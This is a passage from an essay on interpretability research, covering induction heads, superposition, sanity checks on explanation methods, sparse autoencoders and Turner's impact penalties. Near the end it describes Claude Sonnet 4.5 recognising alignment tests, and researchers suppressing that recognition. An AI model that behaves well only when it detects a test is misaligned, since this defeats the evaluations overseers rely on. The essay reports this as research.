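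The tables were too large to read in full, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues wrote that no algorithmic mystery remained in the one-layer model, but that nobody could keep all of it in mind. They therefore had to use the sort of summary statistic that Olah distrusted, in this case the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. An eigenvector here is a combination of tokens that the table maps onto a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If it is positive, seeing these tokens makes the same tokens more likely to come next, so the head is copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the weights. They warned that the measure did not prove a head was copying, since a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens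 less likely to repeat.

### How an induction head works

A second attention layer lets heads use the results of earlier heads, and the main use Elhage and colleagues found for this was the induction head. Suppose a story has already mentioned "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just received "D" again.

When the name first appears, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "urs" also records that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, a head in the second layer compares it with the information stored at earlier positions. The match is at "urs", so the head attends to that position and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. After "urs", the same process raises the probability of "ley". The model can complete a name this way even if the name never appeared in training.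 A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because the position of "urs" holds no record of the token before it.

This account predicts that an induction head is good at matching identical tokens and at copying the token it attends to, so the eigenvalues of both its tables should be strongly positive. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head on these two measures, and all the induction heads fell in the same extreme corner. They had picked out these heads for being strongly connected to a first-layer head, but they decided that the result wasn't circular, because a strong connection could equally well have had negative eigenvalues.

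Their test on repeated random tokens resembles an earlier test of the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues had drawn artificial curves to check whether the neurons responded to curvature or to something else that often appears in photographs with curves. Random tokens isolate repetition in the same way. A researcher who had read only about transformers might have thought of this test too, but Olah had already used its equivalent on images.

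Induction heads were also important outside the small models. Olah (2023) said in a February talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that these heads cause a visible bump in the graph of a model's error during training. He had seen the bump in every such graph for transformers with enough layers. He also thought there was a fair amount of evidence that a more general form of induction head drives in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the text. Universality therefore seems to hold for this circuit among transformers, at least as far as Olah had looked.

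Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models, mainly because of attention heads, as Olah had predicted. But experience with convolutional networks was still somewhat useful. A convolution combines information from fixed relative positions, such as one pixel to the left. An attention head that always attends to the previous token does the same for text, and Elhage and colleagues point out that any convolution can be written as a set of heads that attend to fixed relative positions. A neuron in an image network has a separate weight for each relative position, and a neuron in a transformer can be thought of as having a separate weight for each head. The analogy is looser for heads that choose positions by meaning, such as one that attends to the last verb.

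### Why the neurons were harder

Olah had expected to find features in the MLP neurons, and there were good theoretical reasons to agree with him. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which should make single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. A typical MLP layer also has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so there should be less need for features to share neurons. Once Elhage and colleagues knew what the neurons meant, they would be able to trace the connections between them much as the vision team had done.

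In practice, researchers could seldom tell what the neurons meant. Most of the exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The rest of the old approach depended on interpretable neurons, because a weight between two neurons is only informative to someone who knows what both neurons do.

The team apparently wondered for a while whether the fault was its own. In February 2023 Olah added a note to the paper by Elhage and colleagues, calling their lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. He also wrote that Black and colleagues, working separately, had found strong evidence that typical neurons in language models have several unrelated meanings, and that his team was "relieved" others were finding the same thing. Despite his years with image networks, Olah had been in much the same position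 as a newcomer who can't interpret a neuron and doesn't know whether the neuron is hard to interpret or she is doing it badly.

### Superposition becomes the main problem

In 2020 Olah and colleagues had already called neurons that respond to unrelated things a major challenge and proposed superposition as the cause. They had found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars by their windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Since the network had already isolated cars, the mixing could not be a failure to tell them from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that it saved neurons and did little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

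A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network that can tolerate a little interference can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons.

In September 2022 the Anthropic team published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small artificial models whose features the researchers chose in advance. As Olah described it in his talk, they varied how often each feature was active. When every feature was always active, a model represented only as many features as it had dimensions. As the features became rarer, it packed in more, until it represented five features in two dimensions.

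Features that share dimensions interfere with each other less often when they are rarely active. Suppose five features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, a measurement along a neighbouring direction gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), even if the neighbouring feature is absent. If each feature is independently active half the time, at least one of the other four will interfere with a given measurement about 94% of the time. If each is active 1% of the time, this happens only about 4% of the time, so the model can represent three more features than the plane has dimensions with only occasional interference.

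Olah concluded that if real networks do this on a large scale, each one is in effect a compressed version of a larger network with many more features, most of which do not correspond to any neuron. Researchers who study neurons would mainly see the features that are common or important enough to have their own neurons, and could not rule out that the model would suddenly behave in some unknown way. Olah said that the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would probably depend on solving this problem.

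The evidence for superposition is much better in toy models than in large ones, where Olah called it suggestive. He admitted that he had no compelling definition of a feature outside the toy models, which makes it hard to say how many features a real model has. In his 2023 note, he listed some of the different explanations other researchers had proposed for the same neurons.

In 2021 he was most afraid that language models would be too large, but by 2023 he was most concerned about superposition, which would be a problem even in a fairly small model. He also reported much more superposition in transformers than in vision models. This counts against his earlier hope that stronger models would be easier to read, but does not refute it. The transformers differed from the vision models in data, task and size as well as architecture, and features might still become crisper as transformers improve.

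### Which parts of Olah's taste carried over

Olah's choice of problem carried over almost unchanged. With language models, as with image classifiers, he asked which algorithm a network runs and how the weights implement it. His ideas about what to do next also held up. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had suggested dealing with neurons that have several meanings either by training networks without them or by "unfolding" a network into a larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning.

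An Anthropic team has published two attempts to make language models easier to interpret in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In June 2022 the team changed the function that MLP neurons apply to their input, which increased the share of neurons that people could interpret. In October 2023 it used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activity into many features, to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

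A sceptic could reply that Olah had been asking his question for about seven years by 2021 and would probably have asked it of any network. If so, his keeping it is weak evidence that it was the best question to ask about language models. The discovery of induction heads is better evidence, because it led to a finding about how transformers in general learn during training. But he could not have known in advance that such a simple circuit would matter so much.

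Olah's choice of experiments took more work to adapt. Feature visualisation, which had provided a picture of each neuron in InceptionV1, was no longer available, so he and his colleagues had to develop the algebra of routes and heads in its place. For attention heads, this took less than a year, from the first circuits in early 2021 to the framework paper in December. Olah may have been helped by a mental exercise that suits new architectures as well as old ones. He told 80,000 Hours that when he couldn't sleep, he often asked himself how he would build some behaviour in a network with a given architecture, and he recommended the exercise to others.

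For neurons, relearning took much longer. More than two and a half years passed between Olah's first circuits in language models and the features of October 2023, which came from a model with a single layer. Part of this delay probably came from the difficulty of the problem, not from anything Olah had to unlearn. Image researchers had not solved superposition either, but they could work around it because InceptionV1 had enough neurons with a single clear meaning.

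His judgement of evidence is the hardest part to assess, because he and his colleagues made some mistakes that had nothing to do with vision. One involved a diagram in the framework paper of which first-layer heads each second-layer head relied on. The diagram was very simple, with every induction head relying on the same previous-token head. After publication, the team found that a bug had made its software calculate the wrong quantity, which happened to respond strongly to the connection an induction head needs and filter out most others. The corrected diagram showed more connections, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

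The wrong diagram agreed with the team's theory, so the researchers had little reason to doubt it. Their main conclusion still held because they had other evidence for it, including the test on random tokens, which did not depend on the faulty calculation. Olah and colleagues had also relied on several lines of evidence in their work on curve detectors, for which they offered seven separate arguments.

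Another mistake came from the algebra itself. Elhage and colleagues had argued that because the residual stream is rotationally symmetric, its individual coordinates should have no special significance. That is true of the architecture, but about 15 months later, in March 2023, Anthropic reported that some coordinates do stand out in trained models. The team provisionally attributed this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, because it scales each coordinate separately. A researcher with long experience of transformers might have checked this sooner, but nobody on the team could have learned to do so from InceptionV1, where single neurons obviously did matter.

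If taste consisted only of patterns learned from one kind of system, most of Olah's errors should have come from treating transformers like image classifiers. His expectation that MLP neurons would be readable looks like such an error, but his other two errors came from new software and new mathematics. He was also more cautious about language models than we would expect on that view. He called himself an amateur and said his optimism still needed testing.

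### What remained of the original choices

By October 2023 the team no longer assumed, as it had when studying vision models, that a feature is usually a single neuron. The team kept its definition of a feature, because Olah and colleagues had defined a feature in 2020 as a direction and treated single neurons as the convenient case. A sparse autoencoder finds directions, so its results fit that definition even though few of the directions line up with a neuron.

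The Anthropic team also adopted the vision team's view that qualitative results count as science. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had defended such results by pointing out that the discovery of cells was qualitative. In March 2024 the Anthropic team published *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, which gives reasons why qualitative results may be more central to interpretability than to other fields.

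Reading networks from the bottom up changed more. In 2021 Olah was reluctant to automate any of the work, though he regarded automation as a good fallback. He liked the idea of people understanding networks themselves, and he thought that most proposals for automation combined several immature ideas, any of which could fail. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher still studies features and the connections between them, but the autoencoder, itself a trained network, produces the candidate features. She has to trust it before she can trust what she learns from those features, and critics of the method doubt that she should.

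## Which explanations to believe, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

A researcher who doubts a sparse autoencoder's explanations can borrow a test from image research. In 2018 a group based mostly at Google Brain applied popular methods for explaining image classifiers to networks with random weights. If a method gives the same explanation for a network that has learned nothing, it can't be explaining what the trained network learned. Running this test doesn't require knowing about filters or attention heads. So if judgement of evidence survives a change of architecture, we would expect researchers to have applied this idea to language models early, before they relied on a method.

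### Saliency maps on random networks

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest version shows the gradient, which is how fast the score for a class such as "junco" (a small bird) changes as each pixel gets brighter. These maps look noisy, so researchers developed cleaner ones. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative values to zero along the way. GradCAM marks the regions of the last convolutional layer that raise the score, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that coarse map by the guided backpropagation map to add detail. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at points between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images.

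In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers. They worked back from the output to the input in 17 steps, comparing each method's map with the original as they went. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same on every architecture and dataset in the study.

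With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by importance stayed similar if one ignored plus and minus signs. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers became random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

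The maps had looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that needs no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance with a very small network, which slides one three-by-three filter over a grey image, keeps the positive results and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In a patch of even brightness, either all nine results are positive or none are, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, only some are positive, and the gradient changes. The map therefore traces outlines even if the filter is random. A person who sees a bird's outline in the map takes it for an explanation because it is the part of the image she expects a bird classifier to use.

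Guided backpropagation dates from 2014, about four years before this test. By the time of the test, as Adebayo and colleagues noted, another group had built the method into a system for finding shadows in ultrasound scans. The test is easy to run, so the delay was probably due more to how good the pictures looked than to technical difficulty.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained network and produced a different map for a random network, so it passed the modified test, as did the plain gradient. A researcher who had concluded in 2018 that guided backpropagation never reflects the model had therefore overgeneralized from one kind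 of picture. The practice of comparing a trained network with a random one held up better than the original conclusions about particular methods.

That practice also survived a change of architecture within vision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) followed Adebayo and colleagues' procedure on an image transformer and found that its saliency maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. The practice transferred easily because the inputs were still images and the explanations were still maps of them.

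### Attention weights as explanations

Language researchers had their own attractive pictures, made by colouring each word in a text according to the weight an attention layer gave it. The colours were meant to show what the model "looked at". In a film review, "brilliant" might be dark and "by" almost white.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that such pictures largely fail to explain a model's predictions. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They tested eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. The attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that left a trained model's prediction almost unchanged. The first version of the paper appeared in February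 2019, four months after the saliency tests and more than four years after attention was introduced.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation result convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens and the model reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that another weighting gives the same number. They added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

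They then tested whether the models needed attention at all by forcing a model to weight every word equally. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records for diabetes. They set the news datasets aside because, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

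Wiegreffe and Pinter's most informative experiment gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. If the weights measure importance, they should help this model too. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention weights. Results on diabetes records were similar. On anaemia records, however, the different weights worked as well as the real ones (0.932 against 0.931). Learned attention usually carries some information about which words matter, but a researcher has to check this for each dataset.

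None of these experiments used a transformer, which has many attention heads in many layers. Elhage and colleagues addressed part of the problem by examining a head's attention pattern together with what the head copies, since the pattern alone shows only where the information came from. Researchers still debate simpler uses of attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, but also removes those with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes.

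### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Success suggests that the network represents that property, but the probe may itself have learned the task, since it has weights of its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe can only memorise the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

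The test used ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control, where the labels were random. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the same kind of probe did better on the control (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

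Even comparisons between layers became uncertain. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise their labels. They also found that dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity, whereas shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy.

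This check came about three years after the early probing papers of 2016. Hewitt and Liang observed that earlier papers on probes tended to acknowledge the uncertainty, and some had compared trained representations with random ones. But researchers had not measured how much a particular probe could memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for controls but criticised this one. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in a control task it always has the same label. This makes the control easier than real language in one respect, because memorisation alone can solve it.

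Control tasks have nevertheless moved from recurrent networks to transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how they must be adapted to a new system. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

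The probe's shortcut was word identity in ELMo and position in the newer experiment. Someone who remembered only Hewitt and Liang's procedure would have randomised the wrong thing. A researcher who had learned from the older system to suspect a shortcut would still have had to study the new one to find out what a probe could exploit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the properties for her, including ones she would not have guessed. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, so it looks for a few active features out of a very large number.

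She first runs a large amount of text through the language model and records its activations at one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each token gives a list of 2,304 numbers, which we can call **x**. The SAE's encoder turns this into a much longer list, **z**, by the formula

**z** = f(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc),

where W_enc is a table of weights, **b**_enc is a list of constants, and f sets most of the results to zero. With an expansion factor of 32, **z** has 73,728 entries. Each entry is a latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. Perhaps 160 latents are active on a typical token, or about 0.2% of the total.

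The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec.

Each latent has its own direction, one column of W_dec, and **x̂** is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus the constant. If only latents 12 and 4,050 are active, at strengths 3 and 1, then **x̂** is three times direction 12 plus direction 4,050 plus the constant. If latent 12 responds to legal text and latent 4,050 to questions, the researcher can read these 2,304 numbers as "strongly legal, and a question".

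Training adjusts both tables of weights to make the loss small:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the strengths of all the latents, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild the activations using thousands of latents at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

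The loss doesn't measure meaning, or what the language model does with its activations. Researchers hope that latents which rebuild **x** sparsely will also match the model's real features, and they check this mostly by looking at what activates each latent. Because there are so many latents, they usually have language models do this. One model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". Another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent. If the predictions are good, the latent counts as interpretable.

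### Interpretable features in random transformers

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared in September 2023, a month before Anthropic's results on a one-layer transformer. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the 2018 test, citing Adebayo and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE by asking a language model to judge, from a description of the latent, whether the right tokens had been highlighted.

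In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each token, drawing new noise each time the token appeared. Those scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

Heap and colleagues suggested that the text may be the explanation. Language is already sparse, since each position holds only one token out of tens of thousands. If a list of activations is **x** = D**z**, where **z** is sparse and D holds the feature directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z**. The directions change but **z** stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. In an untrained model, one latent responded to the word "papers" whether the text concerned abrasive papers, student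 essays or vehicle documents. A language model can easily describe this latent, much as a person can easily recognise a bird from its outline. In both cases the method picked up structure in the input and the observer credited the network with it. Heap and colleagues left open how much of the effect comes from the text and how much from the random network.

Trained and random models did differ on another measure, the number of different tokens that activate each latent. In trained models, the latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claimed only that the usual scores cannot show that SAEs find something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there. They also noted that other researchers, studying transformers trained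 on chess, had found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones.

The history of this check reflects better on experienced researchers than the date suggests. Anthropic's October 2023 study had already compared trained and random one-layer transformers, and the interpretability scores distinguished them well. Olah, who had spent years on image classifiers, was on the team that ran this control at the start. But the result did not extend to larger models, even though the basic architecture stayed the same. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random weights in their smallest models, but a narrower gap between trained and random models in the largest.

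Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced them.

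Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping the latent directions close to their random starting points. One such SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, and its ordinary counterpart scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

These comparisons are less damaging than they sound. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a direction within that limit can still have a component of 0.6 along another direction, such as a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE's score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. At one setting, though, it matched the ordinary SAE's accuracy of 0.70 in picking out a concept with a single latent. So some popular measures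 barely depend on whether an SAE has learned its directions, while others depend on it somewhat. Korznikov and colleagues described their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

| Method | In use from | Check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 2014 | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 | about 4 years |
| Attention as explanation | 2014 | Jain and Wallace, February 2019 | over 4 years |
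| Probes | 2016 | Hewitt and Liang, September 2019 | about 3 years |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | September 2023 | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | 16 months |

The delay may have been shorter for SAEs because the lesson had spread, or only because many more people were working on language models by then. In every row, people other than the method's inventors ran the check. Similarly, in robustness research, defences often look strong until somebody who knows them well tests them.

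### A test on a practical task

In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, largely because of a new kind of test.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those in the training data. They compared probes that could use only a small number of SAE latents with ordinary linear probes on the model's activations. The SAE probes did worse, although a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts could be expected to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The team concluded that linear probes take little compute and work very well.

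The team's leader called the gap major in an online exchange that Marks, an interpretability researcher, later copied into the discussion of the results. The leader would have accepted a slightly worse score, but took a large gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either harmful intent was not a real concept in the model or the SAEs were poor. The experiment was only part of the case against SAEs. Other attempts to use them had failed, including one to make a model forget things, and known faults such as missing features had accumulated. The few successes seemed contrived or involved discovering unexpected things. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result.

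*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* supports the same conclusion, reporting that SAE probes did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions. It is not independent evidence, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies. The SAE probing team had published more favourable results a few months earlier, but reached substantially more negative conclusions in this fuller study.

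### The pragmatic turn

The change at Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, when Neel Nanda's team set out what he calls pragmatic interpretability. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team spent most of 2024 on SAEs and that he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The team was trying to improve what he calls "pretty mediocre metrics" for how well an SAE rebuilt a model's activations in an interpretable way. It made progress when it began to ask what it could do with SAEs. They were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but worse than linear probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a concept that the researcher already had in mind.

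Nanda recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that would matter for the safety of very capable AI. The researcher then looks for a proxy task, something objective she can measure on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. Nanda still favours following one's curiosity, but his team aims to stop after two weeks and look for a task that shows whether the work has found anything true and useful. He stresses that truth and usefulness are separate requirements, because a true finding can be useless.

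Nanda's leading example is from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model appeared never to misbehave, but it had often identified the situation as a test. Researchers subtracted its activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from those for a prompt about being in a test. They then removed the resulting direction while the model ran, which apparently stopped it from treating the situation as a test. Nanda says that this very crude method worked, and that the field's ambition of near-complete reverse engineering contributed nothing to it. Anyone who copies the method still needs a control like the one from 2018, because pushing a model's activations in a random direction can also change its behaviour.

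Nanda's account is unusually direct evidence about research taste because he describes his own mistake. Although he had long warned newcomers about fooling themselves, he spent months improving a metric without knowing whether it mattered. His general scepticism did not prevent this. A comparison with a simple baseline on a real task exposed the mistake, and he could have made one earlier.

Some researchers think the task was badly chosen. Marks argued in the March exchange that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, might not help a probe generalise. The result would then be weak evidence about whether SAEs find real features. He also considers a linear probe used only as a classifier to be a method from outside interpretability. If such a probe outperforms SAEs, he thinks researchers should lower their opinion of interpretability in general,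 not just of SAEs.

Another commenter added that an SAE loses some information when it rebuilds activations, so a probe on its latents starts at a disadvantage. The model might also have its own concept that overlaps almost perfectly with what people mean by harmful intent but differs in unfamiliar cases. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would then do worse in this comparison. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would use the SAE to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

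These objections make the harmful-intent result weaker evidence that SAEs miss the model's concepts. They do less to defend SAEs as a tool, because the team leader is still right that a technique that deserves years of effort should outperform simpler alternatives on some tasks.

The defenders also differ in how much they still hope for. One participant in the exchange wanted to continue with "interpreter models" such as SAEs, arguing that only unsupervised learning can reveal something new. Marks never relied on a complete account of a model. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to controlling how a model reaches its answers when no available data can separate good reasons from bad ones. In one study, he and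 his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using data that isolated gender. But a simple method that deleted gendered words later did well on the same task, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought.

### Taste that dated without a new architecture

Nanda's team lost confidence in SAEs while the language models it studied remained transformers. A researcher who had come from image classifiers would have had to revise the same belief at about the same time as one who had only worked on language models. The team changed its mind largely because of better baselines and a practical task. Nanda also credits more capable models, because a year earlier no model was good enough at recognising when it was being tested for anyone to study that behaviour properly.

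Nanda's team first changed how it judged evidence, when it stopped accepting good reconstruction as a sign of progress. Its choice of problem changed afterwards, because complete reverse engineering looked less attractive once the team expected a measurable benefit from each project. This happened while the architecture stayed the same, whereas Olah's choice of problem had been the most stable part of his taste across a change of architecture.

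This makes it harder to measure what researchers lose when they change systems. Suppose an image researcher moves to language models, and within four years half of her beliefs about good evidence turn out to be wrong. We could attribute this to the move only if colleagues who stayed with one architecture had fewer of their beliefs overturned, and the record of saliency maps and SAEs suggests that many of theirs would have been overturned too.

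## Alex Turner's path from theorems about agents to steering language models

Alex Turner gave up the questions that had occupied most of his PhD but carried an experiment over to language models, unlike Olah, who kept his question and had to rebuild his methods. As a graduate student from 2018 to 2022, Turner worked mainly on the theory of agents that maximise reward. In January 2023 he tried a simple edit on a network that plays a maze game, and by May his team was making nearly the same edit to a language model. He has since published blunt assessments of each stage of this work.

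### Penalising an agent for changing its options

Turner's first project concerned side effects, which safety researchers had already listed as a problem. A robot told to cross a room may break a vase on the way because nobody mentioned the vase. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so Turner looked for a general penalty for side effects. He decided to measure an action's impact by how much it changes what the agent can achieve afterward, whereas earlier work had measured changes in the world itself.

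His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent its task and also a set of other goals that the experimenters generate at random. The agent never pursues these extra goals. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them, using Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect for some goal if it takes a certain action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Leaving aside details of scaling, the agent maximises

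R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and the sum runs over the n random goals. The number λ sets how heavily impact counts.

In one of Turner's test environments, the agent can reach its target quickly by shoving a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or more slowly by walking around the box. Suppose each route is a single action, with a reward of 1 for the quick one and 0.95 for the slow one. Suppose also that there are three random goals, on which the agent could score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 if it did nothing. After shoving the box it could score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, an average change of about 0.23. After walking around it could score 0.6, 0.45 and 0.75, an average change of about 0.03. With λ = 1, subtracting these changes from the rewards leaves 0.77 for the shove and 0.92 for the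 detour, so the agent takes the detour, although its instructions include nothing about boxes.

Turner told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that a single random goal was enough to produce a good penalty in fairly large environments. In some of them, the penalised agent did better at the original task than an agent optimising only for that task. When he wrote the first paper, he could not explain formally why protecting random goals should protect the things people care about. Informally, he reasoned that abilities tend to be correlated, since a dead agent can't do anything.

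The method depends on doing nothing being harmless, which is not always true. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised an example from a related paper, in which an agent opens a door on its way out and the wind will wreck the house unless the agent closes it. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a wrecked house, so AUP penalizes the agent for closing the door and preventing that. The same comparison also usefully discourages the agent from undoing the benefits of its own work or resisting people who correct it. Turner said he did not yet know how to keep these good effects without the bad one.

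By then he doubted that the method would make very powerful AI safe, because he expected companies to compete to turn λ down. In the box example, λ = 0.1 makes the shove worth 0.98 and the detour 0.95, so the agent goes back to shoving. He also thought that the penalty did not address which goals a system ends up with after training, and that maximising an objective was the wrong way to think about the systems people should build.

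In October 2024 he added a reason that concerned the change of systems. In 2018 he had expected general AI to take longer and to come through robots and reinforcement learning, and had not expected systems that learn concepts from human language. He wrote that a robot run by a language model might well break a vase by accident, but he found it hard to imagine one that knew what its owner wanted and smashed the vase anyway because it took its instructions too literally. AUP had so far not mattered for advanced AI. He still saw possible uses for it, but thought that one might simply ask such an agent to check with people before doing anything drastic.

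The move from gridworld agents to language models fairly clearly weakens Turner's original reason for working on side effects. Unlike his gridworld agents, a language model can represent what "clean the room" leaves unsaid. But understanding an instruction does not guarantee acting on it, so the change does not show that side effects have gone away.

### Counting reward functions

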